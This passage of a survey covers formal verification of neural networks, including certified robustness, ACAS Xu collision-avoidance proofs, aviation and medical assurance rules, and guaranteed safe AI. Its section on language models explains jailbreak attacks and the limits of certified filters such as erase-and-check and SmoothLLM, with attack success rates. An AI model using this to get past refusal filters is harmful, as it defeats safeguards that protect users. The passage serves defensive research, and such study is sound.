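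Proofs about controllers can have the same weakness. In one benchmark, the task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. To make verification easier, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the error of that approximation.

A specification can also be too strict. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, describe a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6. When a small change made the network answer 6, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported a violation, though an expert might accept either answer. The researchers checked by hand the counterexamples found with changes of up to 3% of the brightness range. They judged that 79 of 695 for the digit network and 35 of 615 for the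 CIFAR-10 network were not real failures.

In a further test, the verifier could accept any label that several other classifiers had given the original image. For the digit network, the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000 images, so ambiguity explains few of the failures.

The opposite mistake, guaranteeing the same answer for inputs whose correct answer has changed, is more dangerous. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits so that people read them as different digits, but kept the changes within a network's certified radius. The certificate guaranteed that the network would still give the original label, which was now wrong.

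### Certified wrong answers and false confidence

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, which need not be the distance to an attack. For example, the linear classifier from the first section answers "yes" at (3, 1), which is 1.6 from the boundary. An attacker who moves the point 3 units straight across the boundary reaches (1.2, −1.4), where the score is −7. The classifier now answers "no" with a certified radius of 7/5 = 1.4, so an operator who sees only the altered point has a certificate for the wrong answer.

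The certificate still shows that no change shorter than 1.4 could have turned a "yes" into this "no". If attackers can only make changes shorter than that, the original point had the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the limit on attackers is an assumption, and the certificate doesn't show whether it holds.

Published certified accuracy would show that the constant classifier from the first section is inaccurate, but a user who sees only a certificate cannot tell whether the answer is correct. In Murray's exact-arithmetic results for CIFAR-10, the certifier approved 46.1% of test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of the certified answers were wrong.

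On the same figures, 78% of certified answers were right, compared with 40% of uncertified ones. A certificate is therefore useful evidence that the answer is right when the image has not been attacked. Cullen and colleagues write that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate, which is too strong for unattacked images.

They also warn that words such as "guaranteed" may lead users to neglect other protections. They accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but think it is more likely to create a false sense of security. They support this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising, rather than with evidence about organisations that use certified models. The benefit of certification is better established than this risk. Most of the uncertified defences described earlier failed against attacks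 designed for them, whereas no new attack can succeed inside a correctly certified radius. A developer can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating the radius and type of change the certificate covers instead of calling a model "certified robust".

Certificates may also help attackers, because someone who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip smaller changes. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would slow down an outsider, but attackers who have the model's parameters can calculate the radius themselves.

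## Aviation, road vehicles and medicine: what assurance is required

Aircraft collision avoidance is the safety-critical use that verification researchers have studied most. Its networks suit verification because they are small, have few inputs and imitate an existing table of advice that their outputs can be checked against.

### The ACAS Xu prototype

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its planned successor, ACAS X, includes a version for drones, ACAS Xu, that advises turns. The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB. That is too large for many certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

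The prototype is the set of 45 small networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Every second, the system picks one network according to its previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possibilities). The network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

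The ten properties describe how any sensible version should behave. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead, the network must not output "clear of conflict", and if the intruder is close and approaching from the left, it must advise a strong right turn. Other properties rule out strong turns when the aircraft are at very different altitudes. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they tested satisfy the two properties about an intruder straight ahead.

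Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, was false for 35 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This later proved acceptable, so the counterexamples showed that the property was badly chosen, not that the networks were dangerous.

Each property concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Both proofs still hold, because the network never outputs "clear of conflict". But a strong turn is 3 degrees per second, so the aircraft stays within 3 degrees of its original heading and flies almost straight at the intruder.

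### Following a whole encounter

Closed-loop verification also models how the aircraft move in response to each advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Both aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method has four steps:

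1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of positions and speeds.
2. Use a neural-network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Start with the cells in which an encounter can begin. For each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this range touches as reachable.
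4. Repeat the third step until a near-collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

In the second case the system is safe for all future time, because further steps would only produce the same cells.

For example, a cell might cover cases in which the intruder is flying level, 100 to 120 feet above an aircraft climbing at 0 to 5 feet per second. An advisory to descend accelerates the aircraft downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the intruder is between 101.1 and 126.1 feet above. If the network could also advise a climb somewhere in the cell, the calculation must also include the range from 88.9 to 113.9 feet, because it treats every advisory possible somewhere in the cell as possible everywhere in it. A result of "safe" is therefore a proof, but a near-collision in the results may be a false alarm.

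Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed one by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed at 6 feet per second squared. It also failed when they allowed the pilot up to three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

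HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof covered only one speed for each aircraft and nearly exact turn rates, and it no longer held when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance.

### Working backwards from a collision

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved the neural version of ACAS Xu safe from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that no such proof is possible for the 45 networks. They made the task as easy as they could for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed.

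Their method starts from every possible near-collision and calculates which situations one second earlier could have led to it. It continues backwards until it reaches the start of an encounter or no earlier situation remains. To make the calculation manageable, they rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the networks, so the program only has to run the networks at grid points and doesn't have to examine individual ReLUs.

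The search found a near-collision in the rounded system within a minute, and replaying the case with the original networks also produced a near-collision. In some cases, a slow aircraft turned too late to avoid a fast intruder. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. When Bak and Tran considered only aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes.

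When the aircraft were approaching the same altitude, random testing with 1.5 million simulations found an average of 0.07 near-collisions, so about 93% of such test campaigns would have found none. When the aircraft were already at the same altitude, the average was 17, but all of those near-collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The backward search also found near-collisions at much higher speeds.

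The ACAS Xu designers had also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but drew them from realistic flight patterns to estimate the average risk. This is a reasonable way to test whether a system prevents more collisions than it causes, but it can easily miss collisions that the system causes. The failures that Bak and Tran found are in an early neural prototype, not the table-based system in the published ACAS Xu standard.

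A formal check also found a problem in a Boeing collision-avoidance network (Cofer, 2023). The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net stores corrections for a network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one each for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks at every point of the original tables and recorded the right advisory wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point has a stored advisory, the system returns it, and otherwise it runs the network. The result matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is.

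| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the Safety Net | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Size of a plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Julian and Kochenderfer give the table sizes for two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets need about an eighth of that memory for HorizontalCAS and about a fifth for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues report larger savings, almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, because they compare the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs.

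Even those figures are too favourable to the Safety Net, because the original tables store a score for every advisory, while the Safety Net returns only the best one. The last row of the table shows that a plain list of the best advisories would behave identically and take less space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage could shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. But packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to 17.4 MiB.

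The case for Safety Nets therefore depends on the full ACAS X, whose tables would have far more grid points. Christensen and colleagues have not tested a Safety Net at that scale. The full system also uses the discarded scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. Directions in the HorizontalCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 50,000 feet away can be about 3,900 feet to one side of the position the system looks up. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead. An earlier Safety Net, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covers the gaps, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and with fixed speeds. They used formal verifiers to check whole boxes of the input space and stored every box they could not prove correct.

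Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that aircraft will stay apart, since the table's advice may be bad in some encounters. The rounding helps here because Bak and Tran's backward search requires a system that rounds its inputs. An adapted version of their search could check whole encounters with a Safety Net.

### What European aviation rules require

Developers of conventional aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous this work must be. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to aircraft functions, and the standard does not assign a failure rate to the software.

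Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it excludes crashes in which the software followed a dangerous specification, as the flight-control software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training as well as the finished program. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The developer derives data requirements from the system's requirements, collects and labels the data, and chooses the metrics and candidate designs before training. The trained model must then pass an evaluation on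 separate test data. After converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, the developer verifies it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. An independent check confirms that the data were complete, representative and correctly used.

Under the objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper (2024), developers should quantify how well a model generalises and show that it is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is approved to work. According to Christensen and colleagues, the paper acknowledges that theoretical generalisation bounds are usually too loose for large networks. They argue that a Safety Net meets the generalisation objective without statistics because every grid point has been checked. This holds for the grid only because a table supplies the right answer at each point, and no such table exists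 for a camera that looks for other aircraft.

EASA accepts formal proof as one kind of evidence but does not require it for every model. EASA reports that its project with the avionics company Collins Aerospace identified some formal methods as efficient ways to meet the agency's objectives, particularly for stability and robustness. The summary of their *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) adds that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

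A larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical ways to show that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. EASA lists its three test cases as ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft for maintenance. The project assessed a range of methods and combined them into a general development process, which EASA (2024) is using in its rulemaking. Christensen and colleagues cite a separate review of certification methods, which concluded that none is sufficient at every level of criticality.

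Europe has no general AI rules for aviation in force yet. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each part of aviation.

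EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also divides the generalisation objective into theoretical limits and evidence from the trained model, which makes sense because the two differ so much in practical value.

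In the meantime, EASA applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product the general rules do not cover. When EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for Asia-Pacific regulators in September, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved learned component.

### The United States and the joint industry standard

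The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Almost all the proofs in earlier sections apply only to fixed models.

Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, AS6983. Christensen and colleagues still describe it as forthcoming. They report that researchers have fitted a few learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, into the existing assurance process up to level C. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level C is two levels lower. Above level C, the conventional methods are not enough.

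A more basic open question is how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. A 2024 NASA report describes many kinds of evidence for learned components, including formal methods, but does not specify an amount.

### Road vehicles, medical devices and the AI Act

Carmakers had two main safety standards before AI became common. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI. Developers must set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the data suit them, and argue with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Formal proof can be part of that evidence, but the standard doesn't require it.

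ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a guide to proving robustness properties of neural networks. It explains how to state a property and how to choose and apply a formal method to check it. The standard does not require anyone to use such methods, though a regulator or customer could refer to it.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration relies mainly on test results. The good-practice principles it issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for test data that are independent of the training data, tests in clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. A manufacturer can also agree a plan with the agency in advance that specifies what it may change and which tests each new version must pass. This addresses a problem with all certificates, which is that retraining produces a different model that the original certificate doesn't cover.

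Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against attacks that include poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. Levy and Perl point out that the Act specifies no acceptable failure probability and no method for verifying one.

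An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. The Act applies to aviation and road vehicles indirectly, through changes to their own laws, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

| Rules or standard | Force | Formal proof | Main evidence |
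|---|---|---|---|
| EASA proposal and concept papers | Drafts and guidance, applied to individual projects | Accepted | Data records, tests, robustness checks and monitoring |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Voluntary | Accepted | Safety argument, data and tests |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, neural networks | Voluntary | The subject of the standard | Proofs of robustness |
| US medical-device guidance | Guidance for a compulsory review | Not required | Tests on independent patient data |
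| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Measured accuracy and protection against attacks |

### Patient records

Developers of medical models also have to protect the people in their training data. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA allows hospitals to release records as de-identified if they remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Both methods apply to the records, so neither shows how much a model trained on identifiable records will reveal.

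In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board stated that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Its opinion treats resistance to known attacks as relevant evidence. Neither system requires differential privacy, but it suits the European test well because it also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. A hospital that uses it should calculate epsilon for each patient rather than each scan, since one patient may have many scans in the dataset.

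### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers often draw it as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For a learned collision-avoidance system, the main claims might be:

- The system gives the table's advisory at every grid point. An exhaustive check proves this.
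- Aircraft that follow these advisories stay apart, within stated limits on speed, acceleration, delay and sensor error. A closed-loop proof shows this.
- Real aircraft, pilots and sensors stay within those limits. Flight tests and operating records support this.
- The computer on the aircraft produces the same advisories as the version that engineers verified. Tests on the real hardware support this.
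- If a limit is exceeded, a monitor detects it and a safe alternative takes over.

The proof of the second claim provides no assurance if the third is false, but testers can use it to decide what to measure. For VerticalCAS, they would have to show that pilots' accelerations stay within 5 feet per second squared of the assumed values. This takes far fewer flights than measuring the collision rate directly, because collisions are very rare.

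Runtime monitors check for conditions that the evidence does not cover. Cima and colleagues say that any performance guarantee requires the inputs in service to resemble those the developer planned for. Some limits, such as those on speed or altitude, are easy to monitor. An unfamiliar camera image is much harder to detect, and the detector is usually another statistical model with errors of its own.

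Suppose that a learned component produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours. A monitor misses one in 1,000 of these outputs, and the backup fails one time in 1,000 when it takes over. If all these failures are independent, the whole system fails dangerously about once in 5 million hours:

1/10,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 1/5,000,000

Testing each part is feasible. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 dangerous outputs without a miss would establish the monitor's figure, and a simulator could supply those outputs. The assumption of independence is the weak point. If a tenth of the dangerous outputs occur in fog, and fog also blinds the monitor, the system fails at least once per 100,000 hours, 50 times as often. A monitor is therefore much more valuable if it uses a different kind of sensor.

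### A simpler controller in reserve

A backup controller can be simple enough to prove safe even when the learned controller is too complex. The backup has to take over while the system can still recover, so the proof must also cover the switch. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger. A filter passes the learned controller's commands unless they would make this measure fall too fast.

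Take a car that must stay at least 2 metres from a stationary obstacle. If the distance is d metres, the filter might limit the speed to

0.5 × (d − 2) metres per second

This allows a speed of 10 metres per second at a distance of 22 metres, 2 metres per second at 6 metres, and zero at 2 metres. A car that obeys the limit can never get closer than 2 metres, whatever the learned controller commands, so nobody has to verify the network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using such functions on a much harder system, the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet.

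The proof still assumes that the car can brake hard enough to follow the limit. From 10 metres per second, the car must decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, which is easy on a dry road. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, the same rule is safe only up to 2 metres per second. The filter also needs the correct distance, d. If d comes from a neural network that has failed to detect the obstacle, the filter will let the car drive into it.

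Interpreting a scan has no equally simple backup. A radiology model can refer uncertain cases to a doctor, but a confident mistake does not trigger a referral. If a doctor also reads every scan, the safety case must include evidence about how often doctors accept the model's mistakes. EASA similarly warns aviation regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

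## Language models and general-purpose AI

It is hard even to state what a certificate for a language model should guarantee, because the model can write anything and users can phrase the same request in countless ways. A radiology model's developers can at least define a right answer, since the model chooses from a fixed list of findings.

### Why text is hard to certify

Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel of an image. A language model converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding, and replacing one token changes these numbers abruptly. Counting the replaced words gives an exact distance but is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while a good paraphrase may change every word.

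Nobody can check every altered version of a prompt either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has more than 10¹⁷ versions that differ from it in three tokens.

Safe output is also hard to specify. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Harm also depends on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Researchers therefore use a stand-in for harm that a program can check, such as the verdict of a fixed classifier.

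### Word changes and sentence embeddings

In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues adapted interval bounds to word substitutions. Suppose "good" can be replaced by "great" or "fine", and the three words have the embeddings (0.8, 0.3), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The first number then lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The ranges for all the words form a box that contains every allowed version of the sentence, and interval bounds can show whether the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the box.

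The guarantee assumes that the attacker uses only substitutes from a fixed list and that they preserve the meaning. The box also contains many points that correspond to no word. These points loosen the bounds, so the classifier needs certified training and loses some accuracy.

Another approach certifies regions of sentence embeddings. A large model converts a whole sentence to an embedding, which is a short list of numbers, and a small network classifies it. Marco Casadio and colleagues used this approach to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Ladner and colleagues report that a benchmark of this kind in the 2026 verification competition has 1,080 questions about a network with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The verifier proves that every point in a box around the embeddings of some known sentences gets the same label. It does not examine the large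 model, so only testing can show how often the embedding of a new paraphrase falls inside the box.

### Filters that check altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter called erase-and-check. Suppose a safety classifier recognises a harmful request in its plain form, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to disguise it. The filter runs the classifier on the full prompt, then erases up to 20 tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each. One of these 21 versions is the plain request, so the filter catches it whatever the attacker appended.

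This proof is sound, but it covers only attacks that add text to a harmful request, and only if the classifier recognises the request without that text. The filter can also block ordinary users. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the filter rejects 19% of harmless prompts.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues published in the same year, makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. If at least half of the responses are refusals, it refuses. Its certificate assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning it always stops working once k or more of its characters change.

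Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, consider a 240-character prompt that includes 100 characters added by an attacker. SmoothLLM makes copies of the prompt and changes 24 characters in each. If k is 6, the assumption is that the attack fails in any copy where at least six of the added characters change, which happens in 97.8% of copies. Under that assumption, a vote of ten copies fails less than once in 10 million attempts.

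Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it does not hold. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate did not drop to zero. For one attack, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore allow a share ε of copies to remain dangerous after k changes. With ε at 5%, each copy is safe at least 92.9% of the time, and the vote of ten fails about once in 50,000 attempts. This more realistic assumption gives a higher failure rate, so the original guarantee was too optimistic, although they call it overly conservative.

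Even the new figure depends on how the 5% is spread across attacks. Researchers measure it as an average over many attacks. If every attack works on 5% of its altered copies, voting nearly always stops it. But if one attack in 20 works on almost every copy and the rest never work, the average is still about 5%, and voting fails against that one attack however many copies the defense uses. The average also covers only known attacks.

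### Two proposals from 2026

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid part of the user's prompt in each copy instead of changing characters. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to judge requests from the remaining tokens. With 70% of tokens visible, the measured success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They also report a guarantee against an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

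The measured result is impressive, but the guarantee does not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide every changed token. An attacker might switch the vote of every other copy, which lowers the leading answer by up to 1 − ρ and raises its rival by the same amount. The lead must therefore exceed

2 × (1 − ρ)

The published theorem instead requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. When 70% of tokens are visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The correct condition then requires a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so the proof does not cover even one changed token. With 10% of tokens visible, the proof could cover about six changed tokens, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falls from 68% to 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

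In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) randomly damage each copy of a prompt and then repair it, for example by paraphrasing, before the vote. They prove that ten copies give at least a 95% chance of refusal if each copy leads to a refusal at least 89% of the time. An exact binomial calculation lowers the requirement to about 70%. This reasoning is sound, but nobody can prove the refusal rate for a single copy, which depends on the attack. Their calculation of how much damage is enough also assumes that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the damage.

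They compared several filters on Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages, and the first three columns show how often attacks succeeded.

| Filter | Appended text | Reworded request | Several strategies combined | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | 38.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 19.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 19.8 |
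| Disrupt and rectify | 0 | 20 | 38 | 36.7 |

The proof for erase-and-check applies only to attacks like those in the first column. Lin and colleagues' filter is about as effective as erase-and-check against the combined attack and disrupts ordinary users far less. In a separate speed test, each query took 7.7 seconds with the filter and 0.7 seconds without it.

### Bounds on what a model will write

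A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues use this to bound the probability that the response to a given prompt will pass a fixed checker. Their program explores the most probable continuations first. If it has found passing responses with a total probability of 50% and failing responses with a total probability of 20%, the remaining 30% has not been checked yet, so the true probability of passing is between 50% and 80%. This range has no sampling error, and exploring further can only narrow it.

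The method worked on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, because it only runs the network and doesn't analyse its layers. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. Long responses are much harder to cover. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely 100-token response has a probability of only 0.003%, and covering half of the total probability would take almost 19,000 responses.

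Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, direct the search toward responses that the checker rejects. The total probability of the rejected responses found is a proved lower limit on the risk, so it can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt but not that it is safe.

Statistical guarantees work best when the answers are easy to check and usually right. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that a method that lets the model abstain could certify outputs in JSON, a structured data format, without any abstentions. On open-ended questions that the model got wrong 80% of the time, the method certified nothing, even with an allowed error rate of 20%.

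### Verifying GPT-type networks directly

In the 2026 verification competition, even vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were hard to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different method on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to check whether small changes to the embeddings could alter the predicted next token. The prediction stayed ahead of the next 19 most likely tokens for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20 of them.

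The certified changes were only 3–7% as large as the smallest change that replaces one token with another. The certified region therefore contains no other text, so an attacker who can only type cannot reach any other input in it. The results are also not a strict proof, because the method treats the network as linear near each input and estimates the error of this approximation from samples. The method doubles this estimate as a safety margin, and Zhang and colleagues found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling can miss the largest error.

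A strict proof exists for a much narrower claim. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model of GPT-2's size chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Attempts to extract a small exact circuit from the trained network failed, so Somani rebuilt the circuit, replacing attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) with short programs. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that the rebuilt circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on the list could also establish this. The proof also shows that small changes to the circuit's final internal values would not alter the choice. It applies to the rebuilt circuit and not to the original model.

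Memory is another obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors. One method halved peak memory but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. The other left the bounds unchanged and saved 34–39% of memory on wide networks. The study did not test a language model. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as the GPT-2 model that Zhang and colleagues studied.

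### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose a way to obtain guarantees for much more capable systems. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of failure.

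A simplified insulin pump shows how the parts work together. Suppose that in the world model each unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by 1 to 3 mmol/L, and the specification forbids a level below 4. If the level is g, a dose of at most (g − 4)/3 units is safe under these assumptions. At a level of 10 the limit is 2 units, which can lower the level to 4 but no further. The verifier can reject any larger dose that an AI proposes, so nobody has to analyse the AI itself, however large it is, provided that it can affect the patient only through doses that have passed the check.

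The other two parts can still fail. If exercise makes each unit of insulin lower glucose by 4, the approved dose lowers the patient's glucose to 2, which is dangerously low. A pump that never gives insulin also satisfies the specification, because the specification doesn't prohibit high glucose.

Critics doubt that either problem can be solved outside narrow tasks. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model systems such as the human body precisely enough for strong guarantees about the physical world. The specification may be even harder to write for a general assistant, whose advice could affect people's health, money or relationships in ways the specification doesn't list.

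One reply is to restrict the domain to areas such as power grids and aircraft motion, where engineers already have good models and can state many of the relevant limits. The world model can also cover a range of possibilities instead of one exact prediction, as in the insulin example, and a monitor can switch to a safe mode when observations contradict the model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on probability and do not require certainty.

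A probability limit is useful only if the world model is trustworthy. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but engineers are only 99% confident in the model behind it, the total risk could still be about 1%, and a tighter proof would hardly reduce it. The replies are therefore convincing for bounded engineering tasks, where tests can establish the model's accuracy, but not yet for a general-purpose assistant.

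The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach. The programme's original plan was to create mathematical languages for world models and specifications, train AI to produce solutions with proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy networks.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This matters for verification because finding proofs has taken so much labor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools. An AI that makes mistakes can still do such work safely, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

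AI-written proofs could most clearly benefit the conventional software around a model, such as certifiers and the privacy libraries in which auditors found 13 violations. Murray's certifier, for example, has a machine-checked proof of its theory but not of its program. AI-written proofs also suit guaranteed safe AI, because an AI could supply a proof with each plan or program it proposes. AI can improve verifiers too, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition showed.

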